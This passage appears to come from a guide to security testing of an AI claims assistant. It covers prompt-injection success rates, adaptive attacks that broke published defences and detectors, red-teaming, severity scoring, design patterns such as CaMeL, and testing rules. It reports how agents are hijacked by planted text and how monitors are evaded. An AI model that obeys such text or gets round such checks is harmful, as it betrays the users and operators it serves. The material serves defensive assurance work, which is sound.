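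In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which measured how repeating an attack affects its success rate. CAISI tried to make an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) carry out five harmful tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to an untrusted address to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25 attempts.

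The formula predicts a bigger rise. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion, and the average would have reached almost 100%. It reached only 80%, probably because some attacks hardly ever worked while others worked often. Using an average rate in the formula therefore overstates how much repetition helps attacks that rarely work. A real attacker, however, would concentrate on the attacks that often work instead of spreading attempts evenly.

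### What counts as an independent trial

Trials are independent if, once the true success rate is known, the result of one does not help predict the next. To keep trials of the portal independent, the tester starts a new conversation each time, clears anything the assistant has saved, and checks that the supplier has not changed the model during testing.

The trials should also vary whatever the attacker cannot control. The person who plants an invoice does not know what the handler will ask or which other documents are in the claim. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes measuring each attack's success rate on Google's own assistants across varied conversation histories, because the attacker does not know those histories in advance. In the portal test, the handler asked the same question all 20 times, so the 35% is the rate for that question,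 and a different question might have produced a higher or lower rate.

Repeating one attack shows how reliable it is but reveals little about other attacks. The portal's overnight injection run tested every combination of five inputs, four goals and five wordings ten times, for a total of 1,000 trials. If all 1,000 had failed, the insurer could draw very different conclusions depending on the question it wanted to answer.

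| Question | Trials that bear on it | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| How often does this whole mix of attacks work? | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| How often does a planted invoice redirect a payment? | 50 | 5.8% |
| How often does one particular wording in that invoice redirect a payment? | 10 | 25.9% |

The first figure looks best in a summary but is the least useful, because no attacker will use that mix. Even the second is calculated as if the 50 runs were independent, although they use only five wordings. If one wording fails ten times, the tester learns something about that wording but very little about whether a sixth would succeed.

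Even a large benchmark can provide limited evidence about a single model. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs. It combined 40 tasks with 56 attack scenarios, and running every combination once on every model would take 42,560 runs, close to the actual total. Its finding that greater capability does not by itself make a model robust is based on many models. But a buyer interested in one of them has about 2,200 runs to go on, all from the same 56 scenarios.

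### When the attacker adapts

The upper bound is valid only if future attempts resemble the tested ones. That is often a reasonable assumption for random faults, such as disk failures, but an attacker chooses each attempt and can keep changing it until something works. The arithmetic in the table is still correct for the tested attacks, but more trials of the same attacks would not make the bound a better estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

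CAISI showed that attacks developed for a specific model can succeed far more often than standard ones. AgentDojo is a public benchmark in which agents handle simulated emails, travel bookings, chat messages and bank accounts. The strongest of its standard attacks hijacked the Claude agent in 11% of trials. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against that model, using some of the tasks in one simulated office. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on other tasks in the same office, which they had held back. Running ten times as many trials of the standard attacks would only have measured the 11% more precisely.

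The testers developed the new attacks in only one simulated environment, but the attacks also worked in the other three. Keeping an application's details private may therefore not protect it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did similar work on a larger scale, attacking 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Their automated search used a language model to write variations of a planted passage, scored how close each came to the attacker's goal, and built the next round on the most promising. Other attacks used reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success. More than 500 people also competed to find successful attacks, for $20,000 in prizes. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against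 most of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Standard attacks | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the prompt with special delimiters | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 2% | 96% |

The search got past three commercial or public detectors more than 90% of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with only a request to summarise the documents, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. The search got past MELON in 76% of cases when it had no information about MELON's design, and in 95% when it did.

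On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and human competitors succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of several hundred people broke it. The result is still a reason not to treat a failed automated attack as proof that a skilled person would fail.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, and they gave the attacker generous help. Against some filters, the search received the filter's confidence score after every attempt. A customer attacking the portal would get slower and poorer feedback, because they would see only the resulting emails and payments, and each attempt would have to wait for a handler to open the claim. But the attacker could build a rough copy of the assistant on the same supplier's model, practise there overnight and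 upload only the best version. CAISI succeeded in moving attacks from one environment to others, which suggests that such practice would help.

All 12 defences also work by influencing the model or by spotting suspicious text and behaviour. Nasr and colleagues did not test ordinary permission checks, so their results are no reason to doubt the portal's second repair, which refuses a lookup for B's policy however the request came about.

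Buyers should distinguish between two meanings of "adaptive". *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls an attacker "defense-adaptive" if the attacker knows how the defence works, and "iterative-adaptive" if the attacker uses the result of each attempt to refine the next. A supplier could truthfully call a test adaptive if its testers had read the defence's documentation but made only one attempt each.

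An automated attacker may also have been trained against a different target from the one being tested. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan used its attacking agent, Shade, on 85 recorded agent sessions. An attack succeeded if it achieved its assigned objective in a single turn. Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, so the Beam model's developers advise caution when comparing models. A low success rate against another model could mean that the model is robust, or that Shade's methods work better against Claude.

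Intermittent results are even harder to interpret when a tester changes several things at once. In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) draws on a study of 14 models to propose a method that combines adaptive attacks with isolated variables. Isolating a variable means changing one feature of the test, such as the position of the planted text, and holding the rest fixed, so that a difference in the success rate has only one likely cause. The method is sound, though Salbego founded and runs ClawSecure, an AI agent security company, according to eSecurity Planet's *J.D. Salbego* (2026).

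### Thousands of successes from a few tricks

A long list of successful attacks can mislead as much as a long list of failures. Companies that train models often use automated tools to generate injections, keep the ones that work, and retrain the model to resist them. He et al. tested the assumption that a bigger collection produces a more robust model, using two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B.

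PISmith looked much stronger than RL-Hammer, producing 7,132 successful injections to RL-Hammer's 4,282. It broke 69% of 560 practice tasks at least once, compared with 33% for RL-Hammer. A task counts as broken even if the tool failed on it many times first, so these percentages are not comparable with a success rate per attempt.

The researchers then retrained copies of the model on each collection and tested them on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that neither tool had used. They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with two training methods. One method rewards the model for finishing the user's task without carrying out the planted one. The other trains it to copy the actions the original model took on clean documents. The figures below show how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

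| Retrained model | With RL-Hammer's collection | With PISmith's collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained by reward | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-8B, trained by reward | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, trained by copying | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by copying | 6 | 5 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is large. With 40 tasks, the others could easily be chance. On Llama-8B, the two collections were also nearly the same size. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. The rates therefore reflect known weak spots rather than typical use. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection of successful attacks does not guarantee a better defence, but weak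 evidence that it usually makes the defence worse.

He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns more rewards by reusing the trick than by looking for another. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's creators had reported that their tool could pass the variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

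To check whether differently worded injections used the same strategies, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent. They reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies and measured how well the list explained attacks from a separate source. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's list levelled off at about 0.2 for Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two rounds. When the researchers rewarded their own tool, PIPETTE, for finding new strategies, its list reached about 0.6. A language model did the grading, so the exact values are less reliable than the general pattern.

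Standard attacks on agents retrained with PIPETTE succeeded in at most 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries still broke up to 10% of the 40 weak spots, according to Zorz. These results come from He and colleagues' tests of their own defence, and suggest that training can make an adaptive attack much less successful.

A tester's report can contain the same kind of repetition. The portal's tester recorded 13 successful lookups of B's policy, using six wordings. These count as one vulnerability because one change to the follow-up code stops all of them. As in the OpenMRS study, it makes sense to count flaws by the repairs they need. An invoice that redirects a payment is a separate finding, even if it uses the same trick on the model, because it needs a different repair.

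To measure how thorough the test was, the tester should group the attacks by technique. "We tried 300 injections" could mean 300 techniques or three. If it means three, the 300 failures are hardly better evidence about a fourth technique than three failures would be.

### Severity when success is uncertain

CVSS has no metric for success rate, so someone scoring the portal's lookup flaw has to express that uncertainty through a metric meant for something else.

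The CVSS 4.0 metric that comes closest to covering intermittent success is "attack requirements". Under FIRST's specification, the scorer chooses "present" if the attacker must win a race condition, where the outcome depends on the timing of two operations, and may therefore need several attempts. The randomness in a model's output is similar, since the attacker cannot control it. But that randomness is part of the model's normal operation on every installation, so a scorer could reasonably choose "none". Another scorer might treat the model's training against injection as a defence that the attacker must defeat, and rate the attack complexity as high.

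An attacker can exploit the lookup flaw over the internet with an ordinary customer account, but a handler has to take a routine action, and the harm to confidentiality is high. If the tester records no attack requirements, the base score is 6.9. If the tester either marks attack requirements as "present" or rates attack complexity as high, the score falls to 5.9. Both scores are medium, but the difference could decide which of two flaws the developers repair first.

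OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adjusts a CVSS score to account for the features of an AI agent. In version 0.5, an early draft, the scorer gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten properties that could make a flaw more harmful, such as autonomy, tools, memory and unpredictable behaviour. The scorer adds up these values, averages the total with the CVSS base score, and multiplies the result by a factor for the maturity of known exploits.

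For the handler's assistant, the tester might give 1 each for tools, unpredictability and opacity, and 0.5 each for autonomy, planning and awareness of context. The rest would be 0 because the assistant keeps no memory, works with no other agents and cannot modify itself or change its identity. The total is then 4.5, and averaging it with 6.9 gives 5.7, if the last factor is 1.

| Method | Main choices | Result | Effect of the success rate |
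|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0, randomness ignored | No attack requirements | 6.9 (medium) | None |
| CVSS 4.0, randomness as a condition | Attack requirements present | 5.9 (medium) | The same for any rate below 100% |
| AIVSS 0.5 | CVSS 6.9, agent properties 4.5 | 5.7 | None, though unpredictability adds 0.5 |

AIVSS is meant to capture the extra risk of agents, but here it lowered the score, because averaging pulls a high CVSS score down unless the agent has nearly all the listed properties. Unpredictability raises the AIVSS score by half a point, but lowers the CVSS score by a full point if treated as an attack requirement. Both approaches are defensible, since an unpredictable system is harder to defend and test, but an unreliable attack is less useful to an attacker. Neither scheme uses the measured success rate. The AIVSS list of properties is still a useful checklist for reviewers.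 Anyone who quotes a score should give the version, because a draft's formula can change.

Microsoft's severity classification for AI flaws rates a prompt injection by what the attacker gains and what the victim has to do, not by how often the attack succeeds. An injection that steals another user's data, or performs privileged actions in that user's name, is critical if it needs no interaction and important if it needs some, such as a click. The portal's handler must confirm the email before B's details leave the company, so the flaw would be rated important. Two people are likely to agree on a rating made this way. However, an attack that works once in a thousand attempts gets the same rating as one that always works, as long as both reach the same data.

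That may be the right choice when an attacker can easily make many attempts, because someone who can try a thousand times will probably get through, but it is less convincing when attempts are limited. The risk depends on both the success rate and the number of attempts an attacker can make before someone notices. At the portal, an attack that puts a stranger's details into a draft email 20% of the time has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in ten invoices, so the insurer should treat it as reliable. If an attack worked once in 10,000 attempts and an attacker could make only 50, the chance of success would be 0.5%, and the insurer could reasonably fix something else first.

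The insurer can also limit the number of attempts, as it did for the password reset. If it suspended an account after five suspicious documents, an attack with a 1% success rate would work for only about 5% of the accounts used. An attacker could open more accounts, but would have to buy a policy for each. The limit helps little against an attacker who has practised elsewhere and submits an invoice that works most of the time.

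An attack that rarely succeeds can still do serious harm. CAISI found that success rates varied widely among its five tasks, which the average did not show. The agent rarely completed a large data theft, but one would do far more harm than a harmless email. Running a malicious program was both likely to succeed and very damaging. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately.

The report entry for the portal can likewise keep the severity rating separate from the success rate. The tester could rate the lookup flaw by its harm and the access it requires, then add: "The portal returned another customer's policy in 7 of 20 runs, and the assistant put that customer's details into a draft email in 4. Each run was a new conversation with one invoice and one question from the handler." The entry should also include the model version and whether the tester adapted the wording after failures.

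## What a completed test does and does not assure

Suppose the insurer fixes every problem in the tester's report and pays for a second test, which finds nothing serious. The managers want to conclude that the portal is secure enough to keep running. Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets a stated security claim, so they first need a claim specific enough for evidence to contradict, such as "no customer can read another customer's policy" rather than "the portal is secure".

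Even with a precise claim, the conclusion needs five premises besides the clean result.

| Premise | Conventional parts of the portal | AI component |
|---|---|---|
| The scope covered what matters | The tester tried every kind of request | The tester also tried every text the model reads and every tool |
| The testers were able and independent | They know web flaws and did not write the code | They can also adapt attacks to this model |
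| The time sufficed | They could follow up odd responses | They could also repeat attacks and try many techniques |
| The test system matched the live one | Same code, settings and network rules | Same model version, prompt, filters and tool permissions, with similar documents |
| Nothing has changed since | No new code or settings | No new model, instructions or data either |

If each of the five premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%. A false premise makes the clean result weak evidence for the claim, though it doesn't make the portal insecure.

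### Checking the premises

The client sets the scope of the test, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with risk, such as the budget or a supplier's refusal of permission. The insurer can't authorise an attack on the model supplier's systems, so part of its confidence in the assistant has to come from the contract and from whatever the supplier publishes.

It is hard to judge a tester's ability from a clean report, because the application may be secure or the tester may have missed its flaws. Independence has drawbacks as well as benefits. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, point out that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, while external teams often lack the power to block one. The insurer could hire outside testers and give a named manager the authority to act on their advice.

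The time allowed for a test affects how likely testers are to find an existing flaw. Suppose managers think, before the test, that there is a 50% chance of a serious flaw. If the test would find such a flaw 80% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 17%. If the test would find it only 30% of the time, the chance is still 41%. Short tests also push people towards easy targets. In some of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, people with limited time kept attacking the same weak area because it produced results quickly.

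A test copy of a conventional application matches the live one if the code and settings are the same, but with an AI component the documents must match too. The test copy might hold 50 invented claims while the live search index holds 4,000 real ones, so a planted passage may compete with quite different text to influence the model's output in the live system. OWASP recommends planting passages that should rank low in a search as well as ones certain to rank first, because later sorting can move the low-ranked ones up.

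The last premise stops being true soonest. Even unchanged code becomes less safe when someone publishes a flaw in its web framework, but the insurer can at least look up which version of the framework it runs. The assistant can change without a code release. The supplier may update the model behind the same name, a manager may edit the system prompt on a settings page, and customers add about 52,000 documents a year. A clean test result from January may therefore no longer apply to the assistant in use.

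### Estimating what the testers missed

Software researchers have used a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many defects inspectors missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose two testers examine the portal separately. The first finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second tester found six of the first tester's 12, or half. If that tester finds half of all flaws, the ten on the second list are half the total, so the portal has 20. In general:

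Estimated total = (first tester's flaws × second tester's flaws) ÷ flaws found by both = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

Together the testers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, which leaves four unseen.

With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a common correction, the Chapman estimate, which adds one to each of the three counts before calculating and subtracts one from the result. The corrected estimate is 19.4 flaws in total. Its usual approximate 95% interval extends to about 25, so the number of unseen flaws could be anywhere from zero to nine.

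Someone also has to decide which findings are the same flaw, and one disputed match can change the estimate substantially. If the testers had five flaws in common instead of six, the simple estimate would be 24 flaws, seven of them unseen. If they had seven in common, it would be about 17, two of them unseen.

The formula also assumes that the testers work independently, and *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) makes the same assumption for factory inspectors. Testers who use the same AI agent tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. If they divide the work, with one testing logins and the other payments, their findings will overlap little and the estimate will be too high.

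The most serious problem is that some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Suppose the portal has the estimated 20 flaws and ten more that neither tester could have found, perhaps because they appear only when two insurers share a claim. Both lists would be the same, so the estimate would still be four unseen flaws when the true number was 14.

The estimate is also too low when the hard flaws are merely unlikely to turn up.

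| Kind of flaw | Number in the portal | Chance that each tester finds it | Average found by each tester | Average found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 80% | 8 | 6.4 |
| Hard | 20 | 10% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 30 | | 10 | 6.6 |

From these averages, the estimate is (10 × 10) ÷ 6.6, or about 15, half the true number. Nearly all the shared findings are easy flaws, so the testers look more thorough than they are.

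More elaborate models are designed to correct for this. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes four types, depending on whether they allow for differences in how easy flaws are to find and whether they allow for differences in testers' ability. These models need more data than two testers provide. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors, which is more than most clients would pay for.

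*Crowdtesting* (2018) uses capture-recapture to decide when to stop paying a crowd of testers. Testing stops when the number of bugs found equals the estimated total. This may save money on ordinary bugs, but it would be risky for security, because the two numbers can match when testers have found only the easy flaws.

There is also little direct evidence that the estimates are accurate. Eick and others, who introduced the method to software inspection, applied it to 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of defects. The insurer should therefore treat an estimate of many unseen flaws as a reason to continue testing, but a low estimate is not sufficient reason to stop.

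The insurer could get a different kind of evidence by planting ten known faults in the test copy. If the testers find seven, they have shown a 70% detection rate for faults of that kind. But developers tend to plant familiar faults, so this rate probably overstates the share of unusual faults the testers would find.

For the AI component, capture-recapture makes sense only for flaws that need separate repairs, such as the faulty lookup code. There is no fixed number of wordings that can mislead a model, so two testers could not estimate how many remain by comparing their lists of successful prompts.

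### The charge of security theater

"Security theater" means precautions that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Feffer and colleagues use the term for when companies and officials present red-teaming as a remedy for every risk from AI. The researchers examined six public red-teaming exercises, on systems that included GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2, and surveyed 104 research papers.

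The six exercises differed in their goals, methods and length. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while expert teams in two cases worked for six or seven months. Only three led to published examples of the harmful behaviour, and none had a complete public account of its cost. The developers often described their repairs vaguely. All six exercises found problems, but none led a developer to withhold a model. Feffer and colleagues warn that red-teaming could become "approval-stamping", in which a company says it tested a model but not what it found or fixed.

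No developer in these cases withheld a model, which suggests but doesn't prove that the exercises were for show. The developers may have fixed enough problems to make release reasonable. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that they chose cases with public reports and could not see everything companies did in private.

The best argument for red-teaming comes from the same evidence, where in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that their team at Microsoft imitates real attacks on finished products instead of relying on model benchmarks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) says that red-teaming helps with AI safety and security but is a small part of the tools needed, and that current efforts focus too narrowly on models.

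The charge also applies less to a security test with a precise claim. Feffer and colleagues sorted the 104 papers by whether people would agree that the behaviour in question was harmful. They placed 69 in the group where people may disagree, as with some offensive text, and only 19 in the group where nearly everyone would agree, as with leaks of private information. A tester who makes the portal reveal another customer's policy does not have to argue about whether that is a failure.

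This reply is convincing about red-teaming as a way to find faults, but it does not support the claim Feffer and colleagues attack, that a product is safe because someone has red-teamed it. In practice, customers should take little comfort from a test unless its result could change a decision. For example, the insurer could commit in writing, before the test, to delaying the next release if testers find any route to another customer's medical report. A test that could not delay anything may still find useful faults.

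### Limits built into the design

A test covers the attacks that the testers tried. Developers can sometimes design an application so that a whole class of attack can't do certain kinds of harm, whatever text the attacker writes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six ways to approach this.

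| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Choose an action on the list, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Alter the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as a number | Make that model return a wrong answer about the document |
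| Dual model | The model with tools handles labels that stand for untrusted text, and ordinary software fills in the text | Corrupt the text behind a label |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before any untrusted text arrives, and software runs it | Corrupt the data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the earlier step, such as a database query |

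The insurer could use map-reduce for invoices. A separate model would read each invoice and return only the amount and the garage's registration number, and ordinary software would look up the garage's account on file. A dishonest garage could still claim too much, but it could do that even if the assistant worked as intended.

CaMeL, the design that runs a program written before the model reads any documents, is an example of "code, then execute". *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. Under that guarantee, untrusted text can't choose which tools run, and software blocks any tool call that would send data somewhere forbidden by the security policy, which someone still has to write.

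In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proves a result about a simpler limit, in which software withdraws an agent's tools. Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and controls, but whose model never obeys planted text. The real agent counts as "relatively secure" if planted text lets an attacker learn nothing about the user's data beyond what the attacker could learn from the imaginary one. This definition allows intended disclosures. For example, an assistant that may send a calendar to anyone who requests a meeting does not fail just because planted text makes it send that calendar.

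Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the software permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The proof holds for every fixed plan and however the text misleads the model, provided that each injection makes only one tool call and that secrets and the software's responses do not affect when the model obeys. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages, but not their exact timing.

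If the software withdraws the email tool only after the agent has read an attacker's message, the agent can send private data before it loses the tool.

An agent that loses its email tool under this protection can't reply to the message it has just read. An agent that can do nothing also meets Dongol's standard, so someone has to check separately that the agent still does its job.

The proof excludes agents whose model chooses every tool call, so it does not cover the portal's current assistant. It also excludes attacks that cause harm without leaking data, such as redirecting a payment. The insurer could come closer to meeting the proof's conditions by having the portal look up the policy and withdraw the lookup tool before showing the model the invoice.

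In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, but the approval lets the agent send one email with any content. Planted text makes the model use up that approval by sending private data before the reply goes out. Limiting the approval to the exact text of the reply stops this attack from exposing the data. A handler's confirmation should likewise apply only to the recipient, text and account number on the screen, and the portal should ask again if any of them changes.

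### Machine-checked proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that software has a stated property, usually with a program that checks every step of the proof. It used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries.

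The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic restated 239 of these tests as claims that, for every possible input under 64 MB, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude proved these claims in a few weeks, patching some bugs along the way, and the proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs.

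No number of fuzz tests could establish this, because there are too many possible files under 64 MB to try them all. But the proofs cover only particular entry points to each library, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory.

Suppose the portal uses one of these libraries to open customers' photographs. If it runs the proved version under the same conditions, the insurer has excellent evidence that a malformed photograph sent through a proved entry point won't crash the library. The proof provides no evidence about the changed claim number, because a program can send B's medical report to A, exit normally, and still satisfy the no-crash property.

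*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people should name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified". A tester's bug report shows that at least one attack works, and another person can check it by repeating the steps. A proof covers every case, but an unnoticed mistake in its definitions or its model of the machine could undermine it. Keles supports formal verification and points out that proving facts about compiled code, as Claude did, removes the need to trust the compiler. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) similarly recommends explaining a proof's specifications, assumptions and limits.

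Developers could also try to prove a permission rule, such as that every path through the portal's code compares a claim's owner with the logged-in customer. This would be more useful to the insurer than a proof that the code doesn't crash, but it would not settle whether a couple with a joint policy should see each other's claims. The insurer has to decide that before anyone can write the rule to be proved.

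| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | This attack works, or these attempts failed | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Permission check outside the model | The lookup tool refuses other customers' policies, whatever the model requests | Other routes to the same data |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't choose the tools or send data where the policy forbids | Misleading summaries, mistakes in the policy |
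| Withdrawing tools before the first untrusted text | Planted text leaks nothing extra, under the proof's conditions | Harm without a leak, agents with no fixed plan |
| No-crash proof | No input of the stated size crashes the program | Permission errors, false information, other entry points |

Of these, the permission check gives the most protection against the portal's worst outcomes for the effort, because it takes a small code change and completely blocks one route to other customers' policies. Testing is still necessary alongside every design limit or proof, to check whether the live system matches the diagram or mathematical model.

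### What current rules require

Several sets of rules require or recommend security testing. They differ in how often it must happen and in how much they specify.

| Rule | Who it applies to | What it requires | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, requirement 11.4 | Organisations that handle payment card data | Internal and external penetration tests | Every 12 months and after significant changes |
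| DORA, general testing | EU financial companies, with exceptions for the smallest | Appropriate tests of systems that support critical or important functions | Every year |
| DORA, threat-led testing | Financial companies that regulators select | A realistic attack on live systems | Normally every three years |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Throughout the system's life |
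| UK AI cyber security code | Developers and operators, voluntarily | Security testing before release and deployment | Again after major updates |

WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed* reproduces the card industry's wording for external tests. The tester must be qualified and organisationally independent, but can be an employee or an outsider and need not be one of the industry's approved assessors. WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed* has the same terms for internal tests. The organisation must repeat the testing after repairs, according to Strike's *PCI DSS penetration testing*, a guide from a company that sells such tests.

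If companies that process card data for others separate their card systems from the rest of their network, they must also test that separation every six months and after any change to it, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*.

Requirement 11.4 calls for a penetration test after a significant upgrade or change to infrastructure or an application. It does not mention AI models. Its stated purpose is to ensure that such changes do not introduce unknown vulnerabilities, so an organisation whose assistant can reach card data has good reason to treat a new model as a significant change.

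The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. In its threat-led tests, testers imitate the methods of attackers likely to target the company, and most of the company's staff do not know about the test. The attack phase must last at least 12 weeks. Companies that use their own testers must bring in outside testers for every third test.

Testing live systems largely removes the problem of an unrealistic test copy, and 12 weeks is far longer than most penetration tests last. But three years between tests is a long time for an application that changes every month, so DORA's yearly tests matter more for catching new faults. DORA would affect the invented British insurer only if it had a business in the EU.

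Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against poisoned data and models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not require a penetration test or set an interval between tests.

Article 15 does not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the new date covers the chapter sections that include Article 15. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says in its summary, *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, that the high-risk rules will start in 2027 or 2028, with the later date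 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. An assistant that summarises car repair claims probably falls outside that list, though the insurer should check again if the assistant starts to influence prices.

Under the UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, developers should test models and applications before release, and operators should test before deployment. Both should use independent testers whose skills suit the system. Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again. They should also help operators evaluate changes to a model, for example by giving them early access. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the code in 2025 and then a European standard,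 EN 304 223.

The UK code deals most directly with how AI applications change, but it is voluntary. None of these rules sets an acceptable attack success rate or a number of tester days. An organisation that complies has evidence that testing took place, but still has to show that the testing was good enough to support its own claim.

### What the report must state

Feffer and colleagues recommend that every red-teaming report include at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the developers did about the findings, and any other evaluations of the same system. To support an assurance claim, the report also needs enough detail for a reader to check each of the five premises.

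The portal's tester could write a separate statement for each claim. Suppose that, after the repairs, the planted invoice did not redirect a payment in any of the 50 runs.

| Part of the statement | Policy lookup | Redirected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant's lookup tool never returns another customer's policy | A planted invoice rarely changes the account in a payment proposal |
| What was tested | Named versions of the portal, model, prompt and tools | The same |
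| Evidence | The tester read the repaired code, and the portal refused every forbidden direct call | No success in 50 runs with five wordings |
| Testers and time | Names, employer, half a day | Names, employer, part of two days |
| Main assumption | Every lookup passes through the repaired check | Attackers will use wordings like those tested |
| Not tested | Database access outside the portal | Photographs and languages other than English |
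| Valid until | Someone changes the lookup code or adds a tool | The model, prompt, filters or document sources change |

The insurer can rely on the first claim much more than the second, because the code reviewer can confirm the first assumption, while an attacker who adapts can make the second one false. The insurer should therefore depend on the payment screen's account warning and on requiring staff to check any new account with the garage.

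A summary for customers can be much shorter, but it should keep the claim, the date and the main exclusions. "Independently tested in March 2026" gives the date but omits the claim and the exclusions, which a customer would need to judge the result.

### When to test again

Suppose the insurer releases code every two weeks, edits the system prompt every month and gets a new model version every quarter. The portal will change 42 times before the next yearly test. Repeating the full 16-day test after every change would take 672 days of testing a year, so the insurer has to match the scope of each retest to the change that prompts it.

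| Trigger | What to repeat | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Any code release | Direct tool calls and written permission tests | A script |
| New model version, system prompt or filter | Injection and output tests, with ordinary documents among them | A script, with a person to examine odd results |
| New tool, document source or kind of user | Threat modelling, then every test of the new part | A person |
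| Higher payment limits or wider access | Severity ratings and tests of the limits | A person |
| New attack technique, or a published flaw in a component | Tests adapted to that technique or flaw | A person |
| A security incident, or an unexplained tool call in the logs | Tests of the route involved and similar ones | A person |
| Twelve months since the last full test | Everything | Different testers, if possible |

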